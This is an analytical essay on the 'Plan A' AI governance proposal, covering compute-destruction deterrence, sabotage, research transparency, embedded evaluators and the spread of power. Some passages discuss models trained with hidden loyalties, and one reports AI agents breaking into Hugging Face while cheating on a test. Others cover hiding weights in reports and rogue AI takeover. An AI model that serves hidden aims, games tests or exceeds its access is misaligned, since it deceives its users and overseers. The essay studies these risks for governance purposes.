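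That answer implies a threshold for attacking. Suppose Chinese leaders count a takeover by an AI, or by the United States, as a loss of 100, and the destruction of their AI economy as a loss of 30. They should attack if they think the chance of a takeover is above 30%. If economic growth later raises the loss from destruction to 60, the threshold rises to 60%, and they should tolerate an intelligence explosion with a 50% chance of takeover. MACD would therefore protect people less as they became more dependent on the compute it threatened.

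Kokotajlo describes how this could happen. After several years, a new American president is enthusiastic about AI, and researchers have made real progress on alignment. American companies announce that they have a safe route to superintelligence and begin. Other governments have doubts but are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so they hope for the best.

He still thinks this would be much better than the present course, because researchers would have had years to make their case for safety and outsiders would have had time to criticise it. He also argues that other countries would be frightened enough to act if they expected the United States to conquer them.

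This defence is reasonable as long as governments judge the risk correctly, but Kokotajlo says the authors' greatest worry is that regulators won't. The defence also compares Plan A with an unrestricted race, so it does not show that Plan A is better than freezing hardware, as Davidson proposes. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of the plan that froze hardware, though his main reservation is that algorithms can't be uninvented.

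Davidson's objection shows that retaliation is uncertain, but an uncertain threat can still deter. A government considering cheating has to allow for some chance that its rival will act. If it would lose four times as much from the destruction of its data centres as it hopes to gain by cheating, a chance of destruction above 20% should be enough to deter it. If it hopes to gain four times what it could lose, the chance has to be above 80%. A leader who expected a decisive strategic advantage might think the gain was that large, so MACD would deter ordinary cheating better than an all-out attempt to win.

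The willingness to act could also fade. Davidson points out that presidents change and that the public may lose interest in a pause. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects the pressure against destroying most of the AI economy to be orders of magnitude greater.

### Other powers, factories and robots

MACD becomes harder once a third power could start a fast intelligence explosion. Davidson gives the example of Europe, where some data centres would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European explosion.

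Suppose that in 2040 Europe owned all of the 45% of the world's compute that belongs to neither the United States nor China, and that the United States and China could each destroy half of Europe's share. If Europe and China cheated together, the United States could destroy China's 20% and half of Europe's share, which would leave 22.5% of the world's compute running. If China had meanwhile destroyed the American data centres, the United States would have only its compute in cold storage against that 22.5%.

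The switches could solve part of this problem. If every European chip needed messages from both Washington and Beijing, either government could stop the chips alone. But giving more governments this power creates more chances for error. Suppose each government had an independent 2% chance a year of wrongly setting off the destruction. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such error would be about 33% with two governments and 64% with five.

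In comments quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes MACD as giving two to five actors the power to start a "global compute winter". He prefers this to a system in which they could cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves. A government that has to give up its own compute has much less reason to abuse the power.

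Destroying data centres would also achieve little if the factories that supplied them survived. When compute is growing fourfold a year, the factories can replace the whole existing stock in about six months, and even when it is only doubling each year, they can do so in a year. Robots could rebuild the factories, so the countries would have to be able to destroy the robots too.

Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all the parties monitor. Davidson says each country's chip factories and robots would be in zones the other could easily destroy, and concludes that carrying out MACD would mean destroying the vast majority of the physical economy. Putting the factories and robots in these zones would make a breakdown reversible, but it would also make a government much less willing to reverse it, because so much would be destroyed. Plan A's cap on robots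 would ease this problem a little by leaving less to destroy.

### Taking the decision away from people

Davidson suggests that as the overhang grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. A cheater could then no longer count on the rival's leaders to hesitate, and the response might come within minutes.

The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable, because a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy and might start a war. If it made one check a day and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 31%. To keep that chance below 1%, it could give no more than about one false alarm in 363,000 checks.

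An attacker who gained control of the system could use it as a weapon. The agreement exists because people do not yet know how to make powerful AI trustworthy, and giving AI control of the bombs would require some of the trustworthiness that the alignment research is supposed to achieve. The system would also need an exact definition of a violation, and Plan A lacks even a procedure for governments to settle disagreements about what is too dangerous.

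The "continue" messages would allow a less dangerous kind of automation. After an alarm, a computer could stop sending them for a day or two while leaders investigated. If the alarm was false, the chips could start again. The pause would hurt the economy, but much less than blowing up the data centres would. This would work only if the cheater had not disabled the switches, so governments would still need another way to stop an all-out violation.

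### Sabotage without an agreement

Governments could also threaten each other's AI projects without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that aggressively tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They argue that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others militarily, and that AI projects are easier to attack than to defend because they depend on large, expensive and exposed facilities. A country falling behind would therefore have both a reason and the means to interfere.

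Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this threat credible and predictable. A government would develop ways to sabotage a rival's project, state in advance how it would escalate, and prepare for attacks on its own facilities. Sabotage might start with cyberattacks and end with missile strikes. If the threat worked, no country could build superintelligence on terms its rivals refused to accept.

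MAIM needs no treaty, foreign data centres or special chips. The attacker would also lose far less from a successful cyberattack on one project than from MACD, so a government might be more willing to carry it out. But without inspectors, each government would have to rely largely on spying to learn how close its rivals were to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that this problem is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A government that misread the evidence could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

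Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold, but notes that several must hold for it to be both necessary and sufficient. In 2026 a researcher tested one of them, that an attack would cause a long enough delay, with a model of military strikes on American and Chinese compute. The model assumes that a dangerous AI system would need a set amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and projects when a country would reach that amount with and without an attack.

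Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's present compute turned out to cause very little delay. For example, suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock doubles every year. If an attack leaves it with 10 units but does not touch its suppliers, it still gets 100 new units over the next year, for a total of 110. That is 55% of the 200 it would have had, and more than it had before the attack.

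The maximum delay from attacks on chip factories was nearly ten times as long. These attacks worked best early, before the country had installed the chips it needed. By the time powerful AI systems had given governments good evidence of danger, many of those chips would already be running, and an attacker would have to hit the data centres too.

Destroying both kept the attack useful for longer, and continuing to destroy new data centres as they opened caused the longest delays. An attack in the last year before superintelligence did not delay it by more than three years in any scenario. The researcher roughly estimates an overall delay of one to five years. Even a single large attack would have to hit several dozen targets, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power.

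The country under attack could also concentrate its remaining compute. In the model, its government gives the leading company 90% of all surviving and new compute for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both data centres and factories. After some attacks on factories alone, the leading company has more compute than it would have had without an attack, because the government has taken chips from everyone else.

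These results cover only attacks on compute, not the loss of staff, and assume that the target government keeps racing after the first attack. They also depend on forecasts of how quickly algorithms will improve. Within those limits, they suggest that bombing could delay a determined government but not hold it back indefinitely.

Plan A would make the destruction easier than in these scenarios. Most targets would be abroad and already known to the other side, and they would include factories and robots, so rebuilding might take longer. But governments could still concentrate their cold storage in one laboratory, and its researchers would have years of published algorithms to work with. If the delay were no longer than in the model, the two governments would have one to five years to negotiate a new agreement, just after destroying much of each other's economies.

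## Publishing frontier AI research

If an agreement fails, the two countries can destroy their new data centres, but they can't take back algorithms that companies have published. Plan A accepts this and still calls for companies to publish nearly all frontier research. It expects some of that research to reach hidden projects, but considers it a greater risk that governments will regulate AI badly because only the companies understand what they are building.

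Under total research transparency, the public could read the training code, algorithms and documentation of every frontier project, including its alignment methods. Companies would keep secret the model weights, much of the training data, some training settings and most of what customers do with the models.

### What people could see

Plan A separates inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, which train new models and run experiments. Each research site is a campus where several companies operate their own buildings, and American and Chinese monitors make sure every company logs its work.

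The logs go into two internal databases. One is sealed, so nobody, including the company's own researchers, can view its contents directly. It holds the weights, some datasets, some settings and the numbers a model produces internally as it runs. The other holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out. Members of the public can request material from this second database, or have an AI system search it and write them a report. They can also buy compute on the campus and experiment on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's staff.

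A public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus. Outgoing data can't exceed about one megabyte a second, and people bid for a share of that capacity. Because the database is public, winning a bid doesn't give anyone private access to the data they take out.

The speed limit of one megabyte a second is meant to let algorithms out while keeping model weights in. It allows about 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and research reports. At full speed, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take less than 12 days to send. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, which for a model of this size would be true only if the thief had to hide them in a small part of the traffic. The theft would take about three years using 1% of the capacity and about 32 years using 0.1%. The weights are therefore safe only if someone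 would notice a large theft in the public record.

Customers' privacy would depend on what they used AI for. Individuals could use a chatbot and law firms could draft contracts without the data centre keeping any record, but only with models somewhat behind the frontier. The data centre would log any use of AI to build robots or chip-making equipment, or to do research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. Guards would carry those records to the research campus for safety researchers to study. AI systems that did AI research would run only on the campus, under the strictest controls.

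### The alternatives and what they would leak

Plan A also considers filtered transparency, in which researchers would work inside a guarded site alongside auditors from both countries. The auditors would write reports, and the two governments would agree on what to remove before publishing them. But researchers could still remember algorithms when they went home, and Plan A expects most leaks to happen this way.

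Algorithmic security would stop researchers and auditors from leaving the site or talking to anyone outside. Even the auditors' reports would be a risk, because someone could hide pieces of the model weights in the text. In the strictest version, people outside would receive only an occasional one-bit signal, such as yes or no, and would have to trust the people inside completely.

Governments could also ban large-scale AI research, as MIRI proposes. Inspectors could enforce a ban by counting chips and visiting data centres, without reading anyone's code. Plan A's scenario includes such a ban for about six months in 2029.

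The table gives Plan A's estimates for the three options that allow training. The last column weights information by how much it would matter to safety decisions.

| Option | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress a hidden project could use | Safety information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
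| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals are based on the assumption that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from training compute. The total for filtered transparency, for example, is 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% = 24%.

The table in which one author calculated these totals labels 67%, 47% and 14% as the share of progress "defended", meaning kept from leaking. That must be a mistake. Plan A's transparency proposal, where the three figures first appear, gives them as the share leaked. If they were the share defended, the totals would be about 22%, 27% and 43%, and the option with the tightest security would leak the most.

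The authors call the figures for algorithms very rough and say they are not security experts. If the figures are about right, filtered transparency is a poor trade-off. Compared with full publication, it would cut what a hidden project could use by 14 percentage points and the safety information that reaches outsiders by 50.

Getting more progress from compute and less from new algorithms, as Plan A proposes, would reduce the leak under all three options. If compute supplied 80% of progress, the totals would fall to about 21%, 10% and 3%. More than a third of the 21% would come from stolen weights, so protecting the weights better would be one of the best ways to reduce the leak further.

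One author estimates a risk of around 20% that a hidden project will overtake the lawful ones, or come close enough to force governments to respond, in the first ten years of Plan A. A government choosing between these options would want to know how much secrecy would lower that risk, but it can't work that out from the leakage figures alone, because a hidden project needs chips as well as ideas.

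### Safety rules that outsiders can check

Regulators under Plan A would have to make difficult technical judgements. For example, a company might propose a new design that is more powerful because it learns from less data, but is also easier to interpret. At present, almost everyone with enough information to advise on such a case works for an AI company and has a financial interest in the decision. Officials could show the evidence to rival companies, which would readily point out a competitor's recklessness, but the rivals would still share an interest in light regulation of the whole industry.

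If the evidence were public, anyone could write a risk analysis, and officials could compare many of them. Courts could check whether a regulator had a good reason for a ban. If a company complained of political persecution, voters could examine the same evidence as the regulator. Many more alignment researchers could also study the newest models, which few people outside the leading companies can do now.

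A METR staff member describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how difficult it currently is to get information from AI companies. METR spent months preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question it sent the companies had to be obviously connected to that risk. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in neuralese, and all four said no. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

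Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the companies' answers. Until the companies had decided what to redact, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once METR could talk to more people, the newcomers raised many points the small group had missed. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

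Publication would also make vague rules easier to enforce. Many AI companies have said they don't intend to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, but "too much" is hard to define. Several have also reported training on the chain of thought by accident. If rival researchers could read the training code, they could object when a company broke the spirit of the promise, even without an exact rule.

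Companies might respond by avoiding research that could embarrass them, such as tests of whether their models misbehave. Plan A acknowledges this risk. Outsiders could run the tests themselves, but they would have to pay for the compute and think of the right tests. Governments could also ignore good public evidence, so transparency would more reliably improve the advice regulators receive than the decisions they make.

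### Hidden aims

A company could train a model to secretly serve the company's interests. The model might seem to follow its users' instructions but favour the company's political allies or obey a hidden command in a crisis. A government could also order a company to train a model that secretly serves the government. Such models would be especially dangerous if armies and public officials relied on them.

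Plan A argues that total research transparency would practically end the threat of hidden aims in AI models. American and Chinese monitors would record each step of training, so a company that lied about a model's aims would leave evidence. The two governments could hide an aim only by working together.

This is too confident, because much of the evidence would stay sealed. A company might use the training examples to plant a hidden aim in a model, leaving nothing suspicious in the code. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors says that most of the training data would be in the sealed database, so people could fully audit it only with the help of AI systems. They would then have to trust those systems.

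Some commenters would rather see the weights published than the code and data. One says that researchers have more techniques for examining a finished model. Another points out that developers increasingly train models by rewarding successful results, and that the code may reveal little about what a model learns this way. The article argues that code and data are much easier to audit than weights. It also warns that publishing weights would be more dangerous, because removing a finished model's safety restrictions takes far less compute than training a new model from published code.

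Plan A offers a partial solution, because outsiders could run experiments on a model inside the research campus without taking its weights off site. They could look for hidden aims in its behaviour and then search the code for the cause. This would make planting a hidden aim much riskier, but a well-hidden one could still go undetected.

### Whether publication would slow the race

Better algorithms are one of the main advantages an AI company can have over its competitors. If every company could see a new algorithm immediately, none could profit much from finding it first. For example, a company that developed neuralese would give up the ability to read its models' reasoning, and under total research transparency it would immediately share the gains with its rivals. Filtered transparency would let the company keep the gains, so it would have a reason to develop neuralese and to persuade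 officials that it was safe.

Séb Krier, an employee of an AI company who once worked for the British government, objects that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to discover new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees but calls the weaker incentive "a feature, not a bug".

One reader of Plan A worries that if companies published everything, someone might combine their ideas into a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. He argues that most past progress in AI came from researchers giving their discoveries away. Google published the transformer, for instance, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. He would allow only researchers with security clearances to share advanced AI knowledge, and would have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. He cites decades of American restrictions on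 information about military radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such limits can work.

One of Plan A's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though he was open to them if they had enough political support. Someone else pointed out that under the reader's system, both governments would learn of any dangerously efficient method. Each could then use it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't.

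Krier and the reader are probably both partly right. Publication would reduce the reward for each discovery but let more people build on it. Some motive to innovate would also remain, because many researchers enjoy the work and better models would enlarge the whole industry's market. Publication alone therefore might not slow progress. Under Plan A, most of the slowdown would come from regulators banning dangerous methods in large data centres, and publication would reduce the commercial pressure on those regulators. Publication is most likely to speed up research done through small experiments, which inspectors can hardly detect.

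### Regulators in different countries

Under Plan A, American and Chinese regulators would bargain over their differences, which they could do only if both could see the research. If the research were secret, the two countries would need a joint regulator, which might have to ban a method without being able to explain why. If the regulator couldn't see the research either, it could set only crude limits, such as a cap on compute.

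Krier doubts that this would work in China. Under Plan A, the public could see what regulators do and why, and he asks whether its authors know how the Chinese state works. He also fears that the monitoring would give governments tools for repression. The AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already use emergency powers to take control of a company, or export controls to stop it releasing a model. Publishing the records would let citizens and foreign governments see what the president can already see.

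The reply is more convincing about technical records than about officials. American monitors could make sure the logs from a Chinese data centre became public, but they couldn't make Chinese regulators explain themselves honestly. The two countries could still compare the training methods each allowed, which may be enough for them to bargain. But Chinese citizens would get much less of the protection against abuse that Plan A promises.

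### Paying for research that rivals can copy

Publication would remove much of the reward for safety research as well as for making models more capable. Suppose a new way of monitoring AI costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $60 million to each of five companies. Its total value would be $300 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $40 million while the other four got it free (a free-rider problem). If the company could keep the method secret, it might win enough customers from its rivals to cover the cost, but the other four would then run less safe models.

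One of Plan A's authors suggests large public subsidies for alignment research. In the example, any subsidy above $40 million would make the work worthwhile. Officials would have to estimate a method's value before anyone had developed it, and companies would have a reason to label ordinary product research as safety work. Reserving a fixed share of compute for published safety research, as in the AI Futures Project's proposed American rules, would avoid the first problem.

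The same author also suggests temporary patents. A company that invented a safety technique could release more capable models than its rivals for a limited time, and officials could vary the length. If rivals could not use the technique while the patent lasted, their models would be less safe. It would be better to let everyone use it immediately and reward the inventor only with a higher capability limit. Even then, officials would be letting one company exceed a limit that is supposed to apply to everyone.

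The companies would also lose very valuable property. Krier compares compulsory publication to expropriation. The AI Futures Project accepts that it would cut AI companies' profits sharply in the short run, and one of Plan A's authors thinks companies might have a legal claim to compensation. He thinks this is worth accepting and would probably be less of a problem than nationalising the companies. Planned Obsolescence, which favours full publication, adds that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

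Governments could reduce the loss by making companies describe all their methods in patents. Competitors could read about a method but could not use it until the patent expired. However, this would restore much of the reason to race, because the first company to find a better algorithm could again profit from it. A hidden project would also ignore the patent.

### Publication cannot be undone

Another reader points out that total research transparency and protecting a laboratory against hackers are almost opposites, yet both have plausible arguments behind them. He concludes that people don't know enough to be sure which is right, and that governments should prefer a policy they can change later.

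This is a strong reason to begin with filtered transparency. A government can later publish information it first restricted, but once it has published something, it can only restrict new information. One of Plan A's authors says in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that full publication is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan, and that the plan could work with less.

But waiting to publish would limit outside criticism in the first years, when regulators would be least experienced and it might help them most. A compromise would be to publish safety cases and test results immediately and hold back the most dangerous algorithms until governments knew how well they could find hidden projects. Some safety cases would be hard to judge without the withheld algorithms, so outsiders would still have to take part of the evidence on trust.

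### How far companies are from this

AI companies publish much less than even filtered transparency would require. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Those two share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

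The fall was partly due to changes in the index, which had new questions and covered new companies. But individual companies also disclosed less. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, and AI21 Labs stopped revealing how much compute it used for training. Seven large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, averaged 36.

A perfect score on the index still wouldn't mean total research transparency. Many of the questions cover other matters, such as water use, pay for data workers and rules for customers. Only three cover training methods, and one of those is about whether outsiders can get code to train and run the model. The index also gives credit for releasing model weights, though Plan A would keep them secret.

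Existing laws require companies to publish little of what Plan A would make public. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents for regulators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of new models, but lets them remove trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act is similar. None of these laws requires a company to publish its training code. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly higher on transparency than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

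Plan A's scenario includes a fictional American transparency law in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the law would do some good but would leave the companies racing as before.

The closest thing to Plan A's openness so far is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, after Amodei called for it. Later that month, the two companies and four others signed a document at the White House that included a weaker pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

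Evaluators need this access because testing a finished model can miss what went wrong earlier. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model it runs internally.

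Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. This gives METR much more access than the questionnaires it used before. But METR can't necessarily publish the evidence for its conclusions, as Anthropic's redactions to its November assessment showed.

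Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious actors and that other information, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Plan A would publish most of what Anthropic knows about training. Embedded evaluation is therefore closer to filtered transparency, except that the company decides what to remove instead of two rival governments.

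OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The companies also choose and sometimes pay their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Yet it pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack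 access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

Even evaluators with full access would have trouble predicting what a model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested situations. Publishing the research would let many more people work on better tests, but it would not solve this problem.

Company staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Under total research transparency, most of what employees know about how a model was trained would already be public, so a company would have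 far weaker grounds for punishing anyone who discussed it with an evaluator.

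## Spreading power over AI

Publishing a company's training code lets outsiders check its claims, but it doesn't give them a data centre, a share of the profits or a say in how people use the finished model. Plan A's principle of "diffusion", or spreading AI widely, is meant to cover more of this. Diffusion can refer to at least four things, and one can spread while another becomes more concentrated.

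### Four things that can spread

Access to AI services is the easiest kind of power over AI to spread. People send OpenAI's models billions of prompts a day, but only a few companies can build models that good.

Building frontier models takes training methods, data, skilled staff and many chips, so releasing model weights spreads only part of the ability to build them. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, companies release some models openly and anyone can adapt them for a particular industry. People who adapt a model still depend on someone else to build the next one.

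A country can host compute without owning it or the income from it. Under Plan A, Mongolia would host about a third of the world's compute, but Americans would own the chips.

Political control is the power to decide what AI may be used for, and it doesn't require building anything. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without making any.

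Under Plan A, smaller countries that followed the rules would get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but little political control. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that, under it, nations would be expected to ban a training method when a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. The United States and China would have most of that clout.

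### Why an explosion would concentrate power

Suppose two companies are six months apart. The leader automates its research and starts progressing ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The gap in capability is now ten times as large, although the lead is still six months.

If the leader can use that gap to disable its rivals, it has a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the leader would also have a pressing reason to disable them, because they would catch up if it waited.

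Power would also become concentrated inside the company. Someone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. Kokotajlo argues that whoever controls all the AI systems will not need people. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best models, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. A company could change every copy of a model with one update, which it could not do to a million human officials who each have their own conscience.

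A model secretly loyal to its maker would be especially dangerous because wide access would help the maker. Ministries, banks, newspapers and even rival companies would install the model themselves, each believing that it controlled its own AI. The maker might only tilt the model's answers slightly at election time until a crisis, when it could use every copy at once. If the model also did AI research, it could train its successors to share the loyalty, so replacing the model would not remove the problem.

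The secret orders might also come from a president, so Kokotajlo thinks it isn't enough for companies to open their training records to the government alone.

Using several suppliers would limit the damage from a hidden loyalty in one model. If four companies each provided a quarter of a government's AI, the loyalty would affect a quarter of the work, and the government could use the other three models to look for it. This protection depends on the suppliers being independent. If all four had copied the same published method or trained on each other's outputs, their models could share the same fault.

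### How AI would become a commodity

Plan A has no separate programme for helping weaker developers catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that slower progress and open research would be enough to do this. The leader couldn't use an intelligence explosion to extend its lead, and its competitors could read how it trained its models.

The shared ceiling would then give followers time to catch up. The critic of Plan A estimates that America currently leads China by about eight months. If the leading American company reached the ceiling in January 2035 and had to stop there, a Chinese company eight months behind would reach it in September. A company three years behind would reach it in early 2038, two years before superintelligence arrives in Plan A's story. Published methods would help both companies catch up sooner, provided they could get enough chips.

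At that point AI would be a commodity, with many suppliers selling roughly equivalent products. Kokotajlo compares it to packaged food, where shoppers can read the ingredients and choose another brand. An AI company that manipulated its users would similarly risk losing them. One reader of the plan expects companies to compete on privacy, since they could no longer compete on capability. The critic doubts that the American, Chinese or European authorities care enough about privacy for this to work.

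Kokotajlo would also like AI companies to automate other people's jobs before their own. The AI Futures Project's list of nearer-term policies includes a limit on the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, an idea that even the critic likes.

But customers would still rent AI from large, monitored data centres. Plan A bans new advanced open-weight models, so a company or a citizen couldn't run one privately. According to the critic, the plan also limits record-free consumer inference to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee and 100 billion with none, so only about one chip in a million would offer the full guarantee. The critic fears that governments could watch almost everything people did with AI, and would drop the privacy rules once the rest of the agreement was in place.

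One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with far more private inference. He also thinks surveillance would be worse in a race, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The comparison is fair, but it gives the governments in Plan A no particular reason to keep their promises.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies. Politicians who believed superintelligence was close might refuse to leave it in private hands, and voters who disliked the companies might reward the most drastic proposal. The reader argues that the government already has the legal authority under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry. A takeover would leave American customers choosing among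 brands that all belonged to the government. Open research would let people abroad see what the government was training, but it would not restore competition in the United States.

### The citizens' dividend

In Plan A's scenario, the American government distributes most of its revenue from compute and robot permits to all American adults. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports payments of $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives different amounts, perhaps because the two sources adjust differently for falling prices. Both sets of figures depend on the scenario's extraordinary economic growth.

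Paying the starting figure of $45,000 to each of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $12 trillion. Selling every robot permit at the scenario's prices would raise $16 trillion, which would cover the payments, but the government could raise that much every year only if the permits expired.

People elsewhere would get much less. Benzinga reports that the United States would pay an average of $1,200 a year to about four billion adults in other countries, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is left out because it would have a similar boom of its own. An American would then receive a hundred times as much as a Nigerian or a Brazilian. Foreign recipients couldn't vote in American elections, so they would have little recourse if Congress stopped the payments.

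According to a footnote in Plan A, quoted by a reader of the announcement, the average person's real wealth would rise about 200-fold during the 2030s. But the average would rise just as much if, among 100 people who started with equal wealth, one received the entire gain. The dividend is meant to prevent that outcome, but nobody could tell from the average alone whether it had succeeded.

The dividend distributes income, but not the chips, the companies or the power to set the number of permits. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income.

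| Arrangement | What citizens receive | How they can influence the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | They vote for politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own, with an off switch | They can stop the machines directly |

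Plan A's dividend belongs near the top of this table. The permits give the government considerable power over companies, but citizens could use that power only through elections.

This matters because few people would have any other source of power. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled, literate workers, who could organise and strike. In Plan A, so few Americans still have jobs by 2037 that a strike would achieve little. A kill switch is meant to replace the strike, though Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly.

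They also give the counterargument that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and that nothing rules out doing so indefinitely. But the comparison is imperfect, because most taxpayers today expect to be old one day, while the owner of a robot company would have no reason to expect to need the dividend.

People could use their dividends to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might still provide them. Many people might save too little, and small investors often can't buy into private companies. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few very rich people, so individuals would tend to buy fewer shares than society needs.

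Kokotajlo says the dividend would shift some economic power to ordinary people, and the limit on growth would keep a few companies from getting far ahead of the others. He doesn't think these measures, or even full transparency, would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He would add honest AI advisers that help voters notice when they are losing power, and international limits on AI built to persuade.

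Politicians have begun to propose dividends too. In April 2026 the American politician Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend" that would fund direct payments, job training and independent oversight of AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The oversight funding would put some of the money toward political control. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI was offering the Trump administration a 5% stake in itself. A stake of that size would bring the public some income but would rarely decide a shareholder vote.

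### More people who could do harm

Each additional group that can build frontier AI is another that could break the agreement. Wider access to AI also gives more people the chance to misuse it, and Carlsmith warns that the risk of a biological catastrophe could rise during a slowdown if defences don't keep up.

This objection is stronger against releasing a model's weights than against selling access to it. A company that sells access can refuse a dangerous request or close the user's account. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the restrictions, and nobody can recall the model. In the discussion of the critic's review, one reader predicted that terrorists would engineer pandemics if Plan A dropped its ban on open weights. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought the defences built in the early 2030s might be enough to prevent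 the worst outcomes. Since that is only a hope, the ban seems easier to defend than his willingness to give it up.

The Intelligence Curse, an essay series that favours decentralised technology, responds to concerns about rogue AI by arguing that a system trying to take over would meet more resistance if many others had capable AI of their own. It adds that if the rogue system could improve itself extremely quickly, other people's AI would be too weak to stop it, and the priority would be never to create it.

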